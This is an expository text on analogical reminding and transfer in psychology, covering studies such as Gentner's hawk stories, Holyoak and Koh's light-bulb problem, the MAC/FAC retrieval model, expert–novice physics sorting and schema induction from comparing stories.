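Problem-solving experiments have trouble separating recall from judgement, because someone who thinks of a story and dismisses it writes the same answer as someone who never thinks of it. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, therefore asked people what a new story reminded them of, and separately how good a match it was, instead of giving them a problem to solve.

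In one of their stories, an old hawk named Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Gentner and colleagues wrote several new stories to go with this one:

- In the literal match, a sportsman with a crossbow attacks an eagle and misses. She gives him some tail feathers, and he promises to leave eagles alone.
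- In the analogy, a warlike country fires badly aimed missiles at a neighbour that makes clever computers. The neighbour offers to sell it some, and it promises not to attack again.
- In the surface match, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers to win his promise not to attack. He later shoots her anyway, with a bolt that carries her own feathers.
- In the events-only match, a country sells its neighbour a computer in return for a promise of peace. The neighbour later attacks with missiles guided by the same computers.

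All four stories contain an attack, a gift or sale, and a promise. These events cause one another as they do in Karla's story only in the literal match and the analogy, and the characters are of the same kind only in the literal match and the surface match.

In the first experiment, 30 students at MIT read 18 original stories mixed with 14 others. About a week later, they read 18 new stories (six analogies, six surface matches and six events-only matches). For each new story, they wrote down any earlier story that came to mind, in as much detail as they could. They recalled the original for 78% of surface matches, 44% of analogies and 25% of events-only matches. The students then rated each pair from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well someone could predict one story from the other. Analogies scored 4.40, while surface matches scored 2.80, barely more than the 2.74 for events-only matches.

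The rating instructions had described a poor match as a superficial one, which may have steered students away from surface features. In the second experiment, Gentner and colleagues gave a new group of raters neutral instructions and had another group rate how similar the stories were overall. They also added the literal matches and tested recall with 36 students at the University of Illinois.

| New story | Shared with the original | Original recalled | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
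| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal match | Characters, events, causal plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Surface match | Characters, events | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Analogy | Events, causal plot | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Events-only match | Events | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Similar characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points, while a shared plot raised it by about three, which could be chance. Soundness depended heavily on the plot and hardly at all on the characters. Across the 80 pairs of stories, soundness and recall were almost uncorrelated (0.008). Overall similarity did not reliably predict recall either. People judged the analogies to be more similar to the originals than the surface matches were, but recalled far fewer originals from the analogies.

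The third experiment addressed the possibility that surface matches share more structure with the original than they seem to, because familiar characters may suggest a familiar plot. A story about two hostile countries, for example, may make a reader think of invasion and betrayal even where the text has neither. The experiment therefore included stories with similar characters but almost none of the same events, such as one in which small countries compete for tourists instead of going to war. These reminded readers of the original 17% of the time, compared with 7% for analogies and 52% for surface matches, which had similar characters and similar events.

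The fourth experiment tested whether recall was poor because students never stored the plots or had forgotten them after a week. Fourteen students read the original stories and, a week later, chose which of two new versions of each best matched what they had read. The two versions were the literal match and the surface match, which differ only in how the events fit together. The students picked the literal match 82% of the time. Another 13 students chose between the analogy and the events-only match, and picked the analogy 55% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

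Students had evidently stored much of the plots, but needed a hawk or something like it to recall them. The fourth experiment cannot establish how they had stored the plots, because a student could choose correctly by remembering that the hawk survived, without ever having thought of the story as one about winning over an attacker. Recall of analogies also varied a lot between groups, from 44% at MIT to 12% and 7% in the two experiments at Illinois, so we cannot give a single figure for how often a pure analogy brings an earlier story to mind.

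### Similarity when there is a problem to solve

Reminding may work differently when people need the earlier example to solve a problem. In a 1984 experiment that Gentner and colleagues describe, Brian Ross taught people six principles of probability, each with its own story line, such as a drunk trying his keys. The story line of a later problem could resemble the one taught with the right principle, one taught with a wrong principle, or none of them. Compared with an unfamiliar story line, people did better when the story line matched the right principle and worse when it matched a wrong one. In 1989, Ross reported that similar story lines made people much more likely to think of the earlier problem but hardly affected whether they applied its principle correctly.

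Mark Keane found a similar split with the radiation problem. In a 1987 study, students heard a story in class and met the radiation problem several days later. Without a hint, 88% of those who had heard about a surgeon treating a cancer with rays recalled the story, compared with 12% of those who had heard about a general. Keane also found that once people had either kind of story in mind, they could use it about equally well.

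Holyoak and Koh tested whether people transfer a solution spontaneously when nothing about the setting suggests a connection. Some sections of an introductory psychology course at the University of Michigan used a textbook that explained and illustrated the radiation problem and its solution. Holyoak and Koh invited 21 students from these sections to the laboratory three to seven days after their class discussed the problem. They also invited ten students from sections with other textbooks, and gave both groups a new problem without mentioning the course.

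In the new problem, the filament of an expensive, sealed light bulb has broken. A strong laser could fuse the filament but would shatter the glass, while a weak laser would leave the glass intact but could not fuse the filament. Of the students with the textbook, 81% proposed aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with one of the ten others. Four students with the textbook missed the solution, and three of them could not solve the radiation problem itself when given it afterwards, so those three had probably never learned the example properly.

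This is a very high rate of spontaneous transfer, after a delay of days and in a different setting. However, the source and target were much more alike than an army and a tumour. A laser is much like an X-ray, and in both problems the thing to be treated is enclosed in something fragile. Students had also studied an illustrated example in class, which may have taught them more than a single reading of a story would.

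The second experiment separated these two kinds of closeness. The light-bulb story was now the source and the radiation problem the target, and 62 students gave usable answers. Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of the story, and in each the solution was to send several weak beams from different directions. Changing the laser to ultrasound made the story look less like the radiation problem. To weaken the structural parallel, they changed the reason for using weak beams: no available machine could produce a strong one. The glass was then in no danger, so the beams didn't have to come from different directions to protect it. Students summarised one version, did some unrelated logic problems, and then tried the radiation problem. A questionnaire afterwards served as the hint.

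| Version of the light-bulb story | Solved before the hint | Solved before or after the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the beam and changing the reason hurt performance about equally. After the hint, the kind of beam no longer made a difference, but students who had read about weak machines still did worse. Their summaries suggest that this was because they had left out the different directions, a detail their story did not need. Only 30% of them mentioned the directions, compared with 66% of those who had read about fragile glass, although the two groups mentioned the use of several machines about equally often.

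Structure helps much more here than it did with the hawk story. This may be because students in this experiment had to solve a problem, so their success depended on mapping as well as recall. The two teams also distinguished surface from structure differently. Gentner uses the form of the knowledge, such as whether it is an attribute or a relation, while Holyoak and Koh call a feature structural if changing it affects how the solution works. The experiment had only about 16 students per version and one change of each kind, so it cannot show how much surface matters relative to structure, but it gives good evidence that both can help a person find a source.

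### A cheap search followed by a careful one

Holyoak and Koh suggested that each feature of a target activates the memories that share it, and that a memory becomes available when its total activation passes a threshold. On this view, a distant analogue is hard to recall because it shares few features with the target and competes with memories that share many.

Gentner and colleagues built a roughly similar computer model but split it into two stages. They called it MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen", and *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) later described it in full. Lining up two situations relation by relation takes a lot of computation, and a person has far too many memories to do this with each of them. The model therefore first runs a crude comparison on everything in memory, then a careful one on the few memories that pass.

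For the crude comparison, each description comes with a list of counts, one for every attribute and relation it uses. If four statements in a story use "implies", the list has a 4 in that position. The list doesn't record who did what to whom, so "the hawk feeds the hunter" and "the hunter feeds the hawk" have identical lists. To compare a target with a memory, the model multiplies their counts item by item and adds up the results. If the target's counts are t₁, t₂, … tₙ and the memory's are m₁, m₂, … mₙ, the score is the dot product:

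t₁m₁ + t₂m₂ + … + tₙmₙ

The model keeps the memory with the highest score, along with any others that score within 10% of it.

Suppose a person facing the radiation problem remembers three things: the general's story, the light-bulb story (we count its laser as a kind of ray), and a time when a doctor X-rayed a child's stomach to find a swallowed coin.

| | Doctor | Ray | Body | Overcome | Prevent | Score |
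| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation problem (target) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Swallowed coin | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Light bulb | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| General | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The swallowed coin scores (1 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 11, and the general scores (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 3. A memory passes this stage if its score is within 10% of the top score, which here means at least 9.9, so the light bulb passes and the general does not. The coin has the highest score even though the episode contains no obstacle and no plan that could help the patient.

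The remaining candidates then go to the Structure-Mapping Engine, which looks for connected relations as well as similar objects. It should score the light bulb story highest, because there too a strong beam would do damage and a weak one would have no effect. The general's story has much the same structure, but it is no longer a candidate. If the person had never heard the light bulb story, only the swallowed coin would come to mind, and it would not help. A hint to think about the general puts his story directly into the engine's comparison, where it scores well. This would explain why one sentence in the instructions made such a difference in Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment.

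Gentner and colleagues tested the model on nine of their 20 sets of stories. In one run, its memory held 36 new versions, four from each set, and the nine originals served as targets. On average, 3.3 stories passed the crude comparison and 1.5 also passed the careful one. The literal match passed both for 78% of the targets, the surface match for 44%, the analogy for 11% and the events-only match for none, the same order as in the human results. A rival model called ARCS, which compares memories in a single network instead of two stages, matched the human order less well. With the hawk's story stored among 100 of Aesop's fables, ARCS responded more strongly to the events-only match than to the surface match.

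It is encouraging that the model's order matches people's, but its percentages are not predictions of how often people recall a story. In another run, with fewer stories in memory, the model retrieved the original story from an analogy 67% of the time, far more often than people did. It also retrieved at least one memory for every target, whereas people often recall nothing.

People care a lot about structure when they have two stories in front of them, but their recall depends more on surface similarity. Gentner and colleagues speculated about why. In everyday life, surface and structure usually go together, and something that looks like a tiger probably is one. A person's memory is also enormous, so recalling cases on the basis of any shared relation might bring up too many irrelevant ones. But Bassok and Holyoak note that when surface and structure don't match, relying on content can lead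 people to carry over the wrong method between problems that only look alike, and to miss what they know from another field.

### Analogies outside the laboratory

People often draw analogies outside psychology experiments, and some psychologists think the experiments underestimate their ability to do so. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the regular meetings of several molecular biology laboratories. He heard between three and 15 analogies in a typical one-hour meeting, many of them based on shared mechanisms. With Isabelle Blanchette, he also collected more than 200 analogies from newspaper coverage of the 1995 referendum on independence for Quebec. Most compared politics with something else, such as family life, farming or sport.

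Blanchette and Dunbar then tried to reproduce this in an experiment published in 2000. They asked people to come up with their own analogies for Canada's public deficit. Most of the analogies had a similar underlying structure to the deficit but little surface resemblance to it. When Blanchette and Dunbar instead supplied the sources and later tested whether a target brought them to mind, surface similarity again had a strong influence. They concluded that people can search by structure when the task suits it, and that the usual experiments underestimate this ability.

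The observations of scientists are the weaker part of this case. Nearly all of the biologists' analogies came from biology, often from work on the same or a related organism, so the source and target shared many surface features. The scientists were also experts, and Gentner and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Laura Novick found that expert mathematics students recalled structurally similar problems more often than novices did. Even the experts often thought first of problems that only looked similar, though they rejected them more quickly than the novices did.

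The political analogies are harder to dismiss, but counting the analogies people produce leaves out the ones they miss. Gick and Holyoak knew that all 15 students without a hint had a useful story in memory, because they had given the students that story. Nobody knows how many apt comparisons the journalists in Quebec failed to think of. People also have many more memories from outside politics than from within it. Suppose someone knows 1,000 suitable episodes from ordinary life and 20 from politics, and recalls 2% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the political ones. That person would produce 20 analogies from ordinary life and six from politics, so about three quarters would come from outside politics even though a political episode was 15 times as likely to come to mind.

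Some of the analogies may not come from memory. A writer who compares the deficit to a family living on its credit card need not be recalling any particular family. Making up an example to fit an argument one already has is easy, and it is a different skill from finding the solution to a problem.

Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino took both problems into account in experiments published in 2015. As in Blanchette and Dunbar's task, people made up their own analogies to support an argument, but the researchers looked for sources they could identify, such as central episodes from popular films. People thought of these episodes more often when the situation under discussion resembled them on the surface, so surface similarity still mattered when people drew on memories from their own lives and had a real use for them. In a 2016 study with Valeria Olguín, Trench and Minervino found that people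 recalled distant analogues more often when they deliberately searched memory for them. This fits the effect of a hint and suggests that recall rates in many experiments are low partly because people don't search their memory.

Lucas Raynal, Evelyne Clément and Emmanuel Sander posed the most direct challenge in 2020. They argued that earlier experiments gave surface features an unfair advantage by using stories whose structure was hard for readers to pick out. Their own stories described everyday situations of kinds that adults already understand well. Each new story could remind people of a stored story that had the same structure but looked different, or of one that looked similar but had a different structure. People recalled the story with the same structure more often, the reverse of what Gentner and colleagues had found.

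These results can both be right if the stories differ in how readily people see their structure. Someone who reads about a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour may immediately think of it as making excuses for a failure. A later story about a rejected job applicant may prompt the same thought, giving the two stories an obvious similarity. Most readers have no such everyday label for the general's plan. MAC/FAC can accommodate this because its crude comparison counts relations as well as objects, so a relation that a person includes in both descriptions raises the score. But the model takes the descriptions as given, so how often it recalls a distant analogue depends on what the person noticed when they first read the story.

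## How the first encoding of an example limits later transfer

People can only transfer what they have stored. One reader of the general's story may remember the fortress, the mines and the victory, but not why the general divided his army, so recalling the story won't give her a treatment for the tumour. Another reader may store the reason, but only as a fact about soldiers and minefields. He knows what the doctor needs, but little in the radiation problem is likely to remind him of it.

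### What a hint can rescue

Experimenters can partly separate these two cases by giving a hint. If someone solves the problem only after being told that the earlier story is relevant, they must have stored enough of the story's structure to use it. Gentner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the radiation problem, where a hint raises the success rate from about 30% to about 75%.

If the hint doesn't help, the structure may be missing from memory, or the person may have stored it but be unable to map or adapt it. A summary the person wrote earlier can help distinguish these cases. In Holyoak and Koh's light-bulb experiment, students who had read about weak machines did worse even after the hint. Their summaries suggested that this was because many had never stored the different directions.

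Even when a hint helps people use an earlier story, the way they first encoded it may be partly why they didn't think of it unprompted, because how a person stores a story affects what later reminds them of it. Seifert and Gray (1990), in *Representational Issues in Analogical Transfer*, tested this by changing a few words of the general's story. A tumour is an intruder in the body, but the dictator in the original story seems always to have ruled from the fortress. In the new version, terrorists have seized the fortress and laid the mines, so they are intruders too. Students studied one version for three minutes, wrote it out from memory and then tried the radiation problem.

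Before a hint, 19% of students with the original story found the convergence solution, compared with 40% of those with the terrorist version. After a hint, the figures were 62% and 60%. The new wording therefore seems to have helped students think of the story, but not use it. Other students rated the two versions about equally similar to the radiation problem, so the change did not make the analogy look closer to people who had both texts in front of them. The evidence is weak because the difference before the hint is between four of 21 students and six of 15. Seifert and Gray report that it is statistically significant, but a standard chi-squared test on those counts shows that it could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

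### How beginners and experts see the same problem

Stronger evidence that people encode the same material differently comes from physics. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper.

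The undergraduates and the doctoral students both made between eight and nine groups on average, and both sorted the problems in much the same way the second time. But the undergraduates grouped together problems about blocks on inclined planes, or about things that rotate. The doctoral students grouped together problems that looked quite different but could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they had to work out which law applied.

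Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the relevant law varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in the final question. A student who had taken one course in mechanics grouped the problems entirely by surface features, and classed two momentum problems as energy problems because the text mentioned energy. A physics professor's groups matched the intended laws for all but one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate used the laws but split the force problems according to the objects in them. These were single cases, but they fit the results of the first study.

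Experts and novices inferred different things from much the same words. When Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how difficult a problem was, the novices chose nearly all the words that the graduate students chose. Two physicists explained their choice of method by citing conditions that the text often left unstated, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces, while two novices cited things the text named, such as friction and gravity.

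Novices and experts differed in a similar way when they described a type of problem. One novice, asked about inclined planes, talked about the angle, the block's mass and height, and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert started with the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each. Her knowledge of inclined planes included solution methods, so recognising the type of problem would also give her a way to start solving it.

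The contrast between beginners and experts is less sharp than textbooks often make it. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts mostly judged by deep structure (the underlying law), but surface similarity still clearly harmed their judgements. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes of more than 100 students each. There was a large overlap between graduate students and beginners in a calculus-based course, so some beginners already sort well and some graduate students do not.

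Sorting tasks show how people group problems they can see, but not which problems they would remember. Laura Novick's 1988 study, mentioned above, tested this with mathematics problems, including the marching band problem. Her "experts" were students who scored high on the mathematics section of a college admissions test, and her "novices" scored lower. The experts recalled problems by their structure more often than the novices did, but they also often thought first of problems that only looked similar. They apparently store a problem's surface details together with its structure, so the structure gives them a second way to find the right problem and a way to reject the wrong one. The two groups may have differed in general ability as well as in what they had learned, so the study cannot show that better encoding alone made the difference.

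### From algebra to physics and back

Training experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides who learns what. Bassok and Holyoak, in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics* (1989), used two school topics with the same mathematics: arithmetic progressions, which are sequences that grow by the same amount at each step, and motion with constant acceleration. These examples, adapted from their problems, show how the topics match.

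| What to find | Algebra | Physics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The final value | An allowance of 50 cents rises by 25 cents on each of nine birthdays: 50 + 9 × 25 = 275 cents | A train at 30 metres per second gains 5 metres per second every second for seven seconds: 30 + 7 × 5 = 65 metres per second |
| The total | Nine rods increase evenly in length from 6 to 10 feet: 9 × (6 + 10) ÷ 2 = 72 feet | A jet covers 25 metres in the first second and 375 in the eighth, with even increases: 8 × (25 + 375) ÷ 2 = 1,600 metres |

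Twelve able ninth-grade students took part in the first experiment. Six studied the algebra and six the physics until they could solve all the problems in a test. The next day, each student received three problems from the other topic, supposedly as a pretest for a new chapter. The algebra students used the method they had learned on 13 of their 18 physics problems (72%). The physics students used theirs on only two of their 18 algebra problems, and the same student did so both times.

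Almost all the answers were correct in both groups, because the students could also solve the problems by a slower method, adding one step at a time. On the problem that asked for a total, the physics students averaged 3.9 minutes and the algebra students 2.1 minutes. As with the marching band, the experimenters had to look at the students' working to see what had transferred.

The students' comments also differed. Those who had learned algebra labelled the quantities in the physics problems and put them into the formula, and gave no sign of finding the problems unfamiliar. The one physics student who transferred the method had to work it out gradually. Reading about a tree whose diameter grew by the same amount every month, she said "It's something like acceleration" and matched the first diameter to "the beginning speed". On the next problem, she spoke more generally of "the first amount".

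Bassok and Holyoak attribute the asymmetry to what students learn in each subject about when to use a formula. In algebra, they learn from years of word problems that the story hardly matters, because the same equation may apply to savings, seats or metal rods. The letters in the formula have no units. In physics, students learn to check that something is moving in a straight line and that its speed is changing steadily. The letters stand for speed, time and acceleration, each with its own unit. Physics students therefore store motion as one of the conditions for using the formula, and a growing tree doesn't meet it.

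Bassok and Holyoak's second experiment counts against the idea that motion problems are harder to learn from. They taught the algebraic formulas to 22 college students. Some students saw only motion problems as examples, and the others saw only problems about money or people. Students with motion examples later used the method on 85% of problems about money or people, and the others used it on 75% of motion problems. So examples from physics did not restrict transfer when the students learned them as examples of algebra.

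What students read just before the new problems also affected transfer. In a third experiment, 32 students learned the algebra and then tried physics problems. Four of the 12 who had just read about the concepts of motion used the algebraic method on at least one problem, compared with 16 of the 20 who had read a general introduction to physics or only a short heading. Reading about motion probably led students to treat motion as part of the problem.

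The main result comes from only six students in each group, although an earlier classroom study by Bassok and Holyoak found the same pattern. They also point out that they never gave the physics students a hint. It is therefore unclear whether those students could have applied their method beyond motion problems if someone had told them it was relevant.

### Methods people use too readily

The physics students attached too many conditions to their method, but people can also attach too few and use a method where a better one is available. The water-jar puzzles Abraham Luchins published in 1942 are the standard example. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can measure out 100 units by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same steps solve every practice problem.

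The next problem has jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The long method still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), but adding 15 and 3 is much easier. Most people who have practised the long method use it here too, while people without the practice use the short one. Some of those who practised then fail on a problem that the long method cannot solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the practised steps give 42, while 28 − 3 gives the right answer.

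In one comparison, 58% of schoolchildren failed a problem of this last kind under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters told a class that they were timing the test and that it would affect grades, and remarked on how slow the children were, all but three of 98 failed it. The children could surely subtract 3 from 28, but they seem to have learned "this is how to do jar problems" instead of a method that suits certain quantities. A warning can help much as a hint does. After Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half used the simplest solution on the remaining problems.

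Knowledge built up over years can have a similar effect. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) describes three experiments with puzzles in which people look for one word that goes with three others. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on such puzzles than people who knew little, because "plate" made them think of "home plate". Their baseball knowledge was well organised and easy to recall, but it led them to consider the wrong words.

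### Wording, labels and named categories

If people often store relations in a form that is too specific, describing the relations more generally should help. *The Effect of Alternative Representations of Relational Structure on Analogical Access* (Clement, 1990) uses passages about imaginary creatures and devices. In one pair, the first passage describes creatures called Tams, which eat minerals from rocks and move on when the supply runs out. The second describes satellites that photograph planets and change path when there are no new pictures to take. In the specific version, a Tam wriggles its belly to loosen minerals and slurps them in, while the satellite snaps pictures. In the abstract version, the Tam "gathers" minerals and the satellite "collects" pictures. The abstract version is still about Tams and satellites, so it isn't a schema.

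People learned five passages and, two days later, tried to name the one that matched each new passage. People given abstract wording found more of the correct matches than people given specific wording, and were less often misled by passages that only looked alike. In a separate check, readers identified the underlying structure equally well in both versions. The abstract wording may also have been slightly easier to remember, which could account for part of the benefit. Clement also told people to look for analogies, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice one unprompted.

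A single sentence naming the pattern in an example may be enough to help people transfer it later. In *Relational labeling unlocks inert knowledge*, Jamrozik and Gentner (2020) asked students to read short passages about patterns that occur in many fields. One was the positive feedback loop, in which a change causes more of the same change. For example, melting polar ice makes the planet warmer, which melts more ice, and a microphone too close to its speaker picks up its own sound and makes it louder. Some students also read a relational label for each passage, which was a sentence naming its pattern. The label for passages about another pattern was "This is an example of inoculation".

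After a 15-minute break, the students read ten new passages and wrote down any earlier ones that came to mind. For each new passage, one earlier passage had the same structure and another came from the same field, such as medicine. The table gives the average number of each kind that students recalled, out of ten, when the labels came before the passages.

| Relational labels | Same structure | Same field |
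| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| First passages only | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| New passages only | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Both | 5.7 | 2.3 |

Labelling the first passages roughly doubled recall by structure. Students who had labels on both sets of passages may simply have matched the words of the labels, but students who had labels on only one set could not have done so. Labels on the new passages helped too, so a person can sometimes make up for a poor encoding of the source by describing the target better.

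Jamrozik and Gentner think that people encode objects in much the same way wherever they meet them, but encode relations differently in different settings. In a second experiment, they therefore compared relational labels with labels that named the field, such as "anatomy". Relational labels at first reading again raised recall by structure, from 2.4 to 4.3 passages out of ten. Labels naming the field did not reliably raise recall by field, as expected if people already encode that information consistently. Students who saw relational labels at first reading also recalled fewer passages from the same field, which could be a drawback when an example from that field is more useful.

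These students only had to recall passages. Snoddy and Kurtz (2017), in *Promoting Spontaneous Analogical Transfer*, instead tested problem solving after teaching some students a principle as a named category. The principle was to prevent a large, damaging event by repeatedly causing small versions of it, as foresters do when they set small fires to prevent a big one. Students in the category group read four cases about natural disasters, each described as an example of the "Tongo category". They summarised what made each case a member, then described the category. Other students compared two cases, or two pairs of cases, without the category framing.

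All the participants who had studied cases then received a problem about protecting against computer hackers, which appeared to be part of a separate study. A baseline group tried the problem without studying any cases.

| Study task | Solved without a hint | Solved with a hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cases | 9% | Not tested |
| Compared two cases | 13% | 55% |
| Compared two pairs of cases | 22% | 66% |
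| Learned a named category | 34% | 62% |

When given a hint, the three groups that had studied cases did not differ reliably, so the students who learned the category were probably not much better at using the principle. They were better at thinking of it than students who had compared only two cases, but the difference between them and students who had compared two pairs could be chance. In a second experiment that tested only what new cases brought to mind, the category group did better than both comparison groups.

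Snoddy and Kurtz suggest that people with a category can recognise a new case as a member directly, as they recognise a dog, without first being reminded of an earlier case. Naming the category may not be crucial. Kurtz and Honke (2020) found, in *Sorting out the problem of inert knowledge*, that sorting cases into categories produced more spontaneous transfer in students than comparing two cases, and they repeated this result with a larger sample. However, a variation on the sorting task did no better than comparison, so the details of the task matter. Even with the named category, about two thirds of Snoddy and Kurtz's students missed the solution without a hint, and more than a third still missed it with one.

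### Concrete or abstract examples in mathematics

If specific content can get in the way of transfer, perhaps teachers should leave it out. Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler argued for something close to this in *Science* in 2008. They taught undergraduates a mathematical system with three elements, which works like addition but keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3. So 1 + 1 = 2, but 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1.

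Some students learned the system as rules for combining arbitrary symbols. Others learned it from one or more concrete examples, such as measuring cups. Combining two cups that are each two thirds full, for instance, makes one full cup and leaves a third of a cup, which is the answer. All the students then had to work out the rules of an invented children's game with the same structure, in which players point at objects and the last player has to point at the right one.

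Students who had learned the symbols answered about three quarters of the game's questions correctly, compared with about half for those who had learned from concrete examples. Kaminski and colleagues had told everyone that the game's rules were like those of the system they had learned, so the concrete group's poor results are hard to attribute to a failure to think of the earlier lesson. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported that students who saw only the abstract version also did better than students who saw a mixture of concrete and abstract versions. In Ohio State University's press release, *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008), Sloutsky said that the findings "cast doubt on a long-standing belief in education".

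Critics objected that the game resembled the symbols much more than the cups. In both the game and the symbol lesson, students apply arbitrary rules to things that do not stand for amounts. A student with the cups can answer by adding quantities and taking away a full cup, which is sensible but doesn't help with objects that have no quantity. The symbol lesson was therefore both more abstract and more like the test, and the design could not separate the effects of these two differences.

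De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, addressed this by adding a test on a new concrete case. They confirmed that students who learned from symbols did better on the original game, but found that students who learned from a concrete example transferred well to the new case. The students' explanations also raised doubts about whether the symbol learners understood the mathematical system or only the rules for combining symbols.

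Kaminski and colleagues defended their view in 2013 with five further experiments on the same three-element system. They again found better transfer from sparse examples, and argued that the extra information in a concrete example makes the example harder to align with a new case. But *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (2020) reports that students who trained with improved concrete examples did as well as those who trained with abstract ones, or better. On this account, the original concrete examples were poor, and small changes to the lesson removed the advantage of abstract examples.

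The evidence does not support a general rule against concrete examples. Nearly all the evidence in this dispute comes from studies of one small mathematical system, and the result changes with the test and the quality of the examples. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that concrete content hinders transfer when learners take it to be part of the method. That would also explain why motion problems restricted transfer in Bassok and Holyoak's physics lesson but not in their algebra lesson, where students already expected a problem's story to be irrelevant.

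## How comparing examples produces a schema

A label or a named category gives people a ready-made general description of an example. People can also work out a general description themselves by looking for what two examples have in common. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, returned to the radiation problem to test whether students form a schema this way and whether it helps them solve the problem.

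### What students get from one story

In the first half of this work, Gick and Holyoak gave each student at most one story with a convergence solution and tried three ways to help them store it in a more general form, none of which had much effect. They asked some students to summarise the story, which might draw attention to its main point. For others, they added a statement of the principle that someone who needs a large force but cannot apply it directly may succeed by applying many small forces from different directions at once. The third aid was a pair of diagrams, one showing a single large arrow pointing at a target and the other showing several small arrows meeting there.

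Some students saw only the diagrams, supposedly for a memory test. *Visual representation in analogical problem solving* (Beveridge and Parkins, 1987) reports that 7% of them solved the radiation problem before a hint, about the same as people given no help. After the hint the total rose to about 70% (Pedone et al., 2001), so most students could use the diagrams once they knew to try. Adding the diagrams to a story also did not help. Before the hint, 23% of students with both a story and the diagrams found the solution, compared with 40% of those with the story alone. Gick and Holyoak suggested that the arrows in the diagrams meant nothing to students at first, and that students who also had a story saw them as roads or hoses.

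If that is right, diagrams that show forces moving should work better. Pedone et al. animated the arrows to appear to move towards the target, and 55% of students then solved the problem without a hint. Students who saw the same arrows without animation did no better than students who saw no diagram, 11% of whom solved it. Moving arrows that pointed outwards did not help, so the animation did more than hold people's attention. In another experiment, a written statement of the convergence principle also made people more likely to use the still diagrams unprompted. The same kind of statement had done little for Gick and Holyoak's students who read one story, perhaps because readers of the general's story can take the statement as a remark about armies.

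Beveridge and Parkins thought the diagrams left out something more basic, the way weak rays add up where they meet. They fanned out a pile of transparent blue strips, hinged near one end, so that the strips were pale on their own and dark where they overlapped. Of the university students who watched this, 95% solved the radiation problem, a figure psychologists often cite as a triumph for visual analogies. The strips probably helped, but by much less than that figure suggests, because 57% of the control group solved the problem without seeing or reading anything first, several times the usual rate.

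### Adding a second story

In the second half of the work, students read two stories. One pair consisted of the general's story and a story about a fire chief. In the second story, a shed is on fire. There is plenty of water nearby, but people have only small buckets, and throwing one bucketful at a time has no effect. The fire chief has everyone fill a bucket and stand in a circle around the shed. At a shout they all throw their water together, and the fire dies down.

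Students who summarised two stories and wrote down how they were similar found the convergence solution more often than students who had read only one such story, both before receiving a hint and in total. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) put the advantage at 0.65 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment on learning.

Gick and Holyoak used the students' descriptions of the similarities to check whether a schema helped them solve the radiation problem. They graded each description as good, intermediate or poor, depending on how much of the convergence solution it included. The better the description, the more likely the student was to solve the problem, with or without a hint. Nobody had asked these students to extract a method. Many arrived at one simply by describing what the stories shared, while others wrote about something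 else. As with Novick and Holyoak's mathematics students, though, the link between the quality of the description and success on the problem is only a correlation.

The principle and the diagrams became useful when students had two stories to compare. In one experiment, 143 students read the general's story and the fire chief's, and for about half of them each story ended with the principle. Those students transferred the solution much more often than the others. Readers who see the same sentence after stories about a battle and a fire have reason to think it isn't specifically about either. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this study, from 2023. It succeeded, and the principle again clearly improved transfer from a pair of stories.

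### From two stories to a schema

Structure mapping could explain how comparing the stories produces a schema. The reader lines up the relations in the stories and pairs the things that play the same roles, such as the fortress with the shed and the general with the fire chief. The reader then keeps only a description that fits both members of each pair and drops anything unpaired, such as the villages.

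| | General | Fire chief | Schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Capture a fortress | Put out a burning shed | Overcome a target in the centre |
| Resources | A large army | Plenty of water | Enough force in total |
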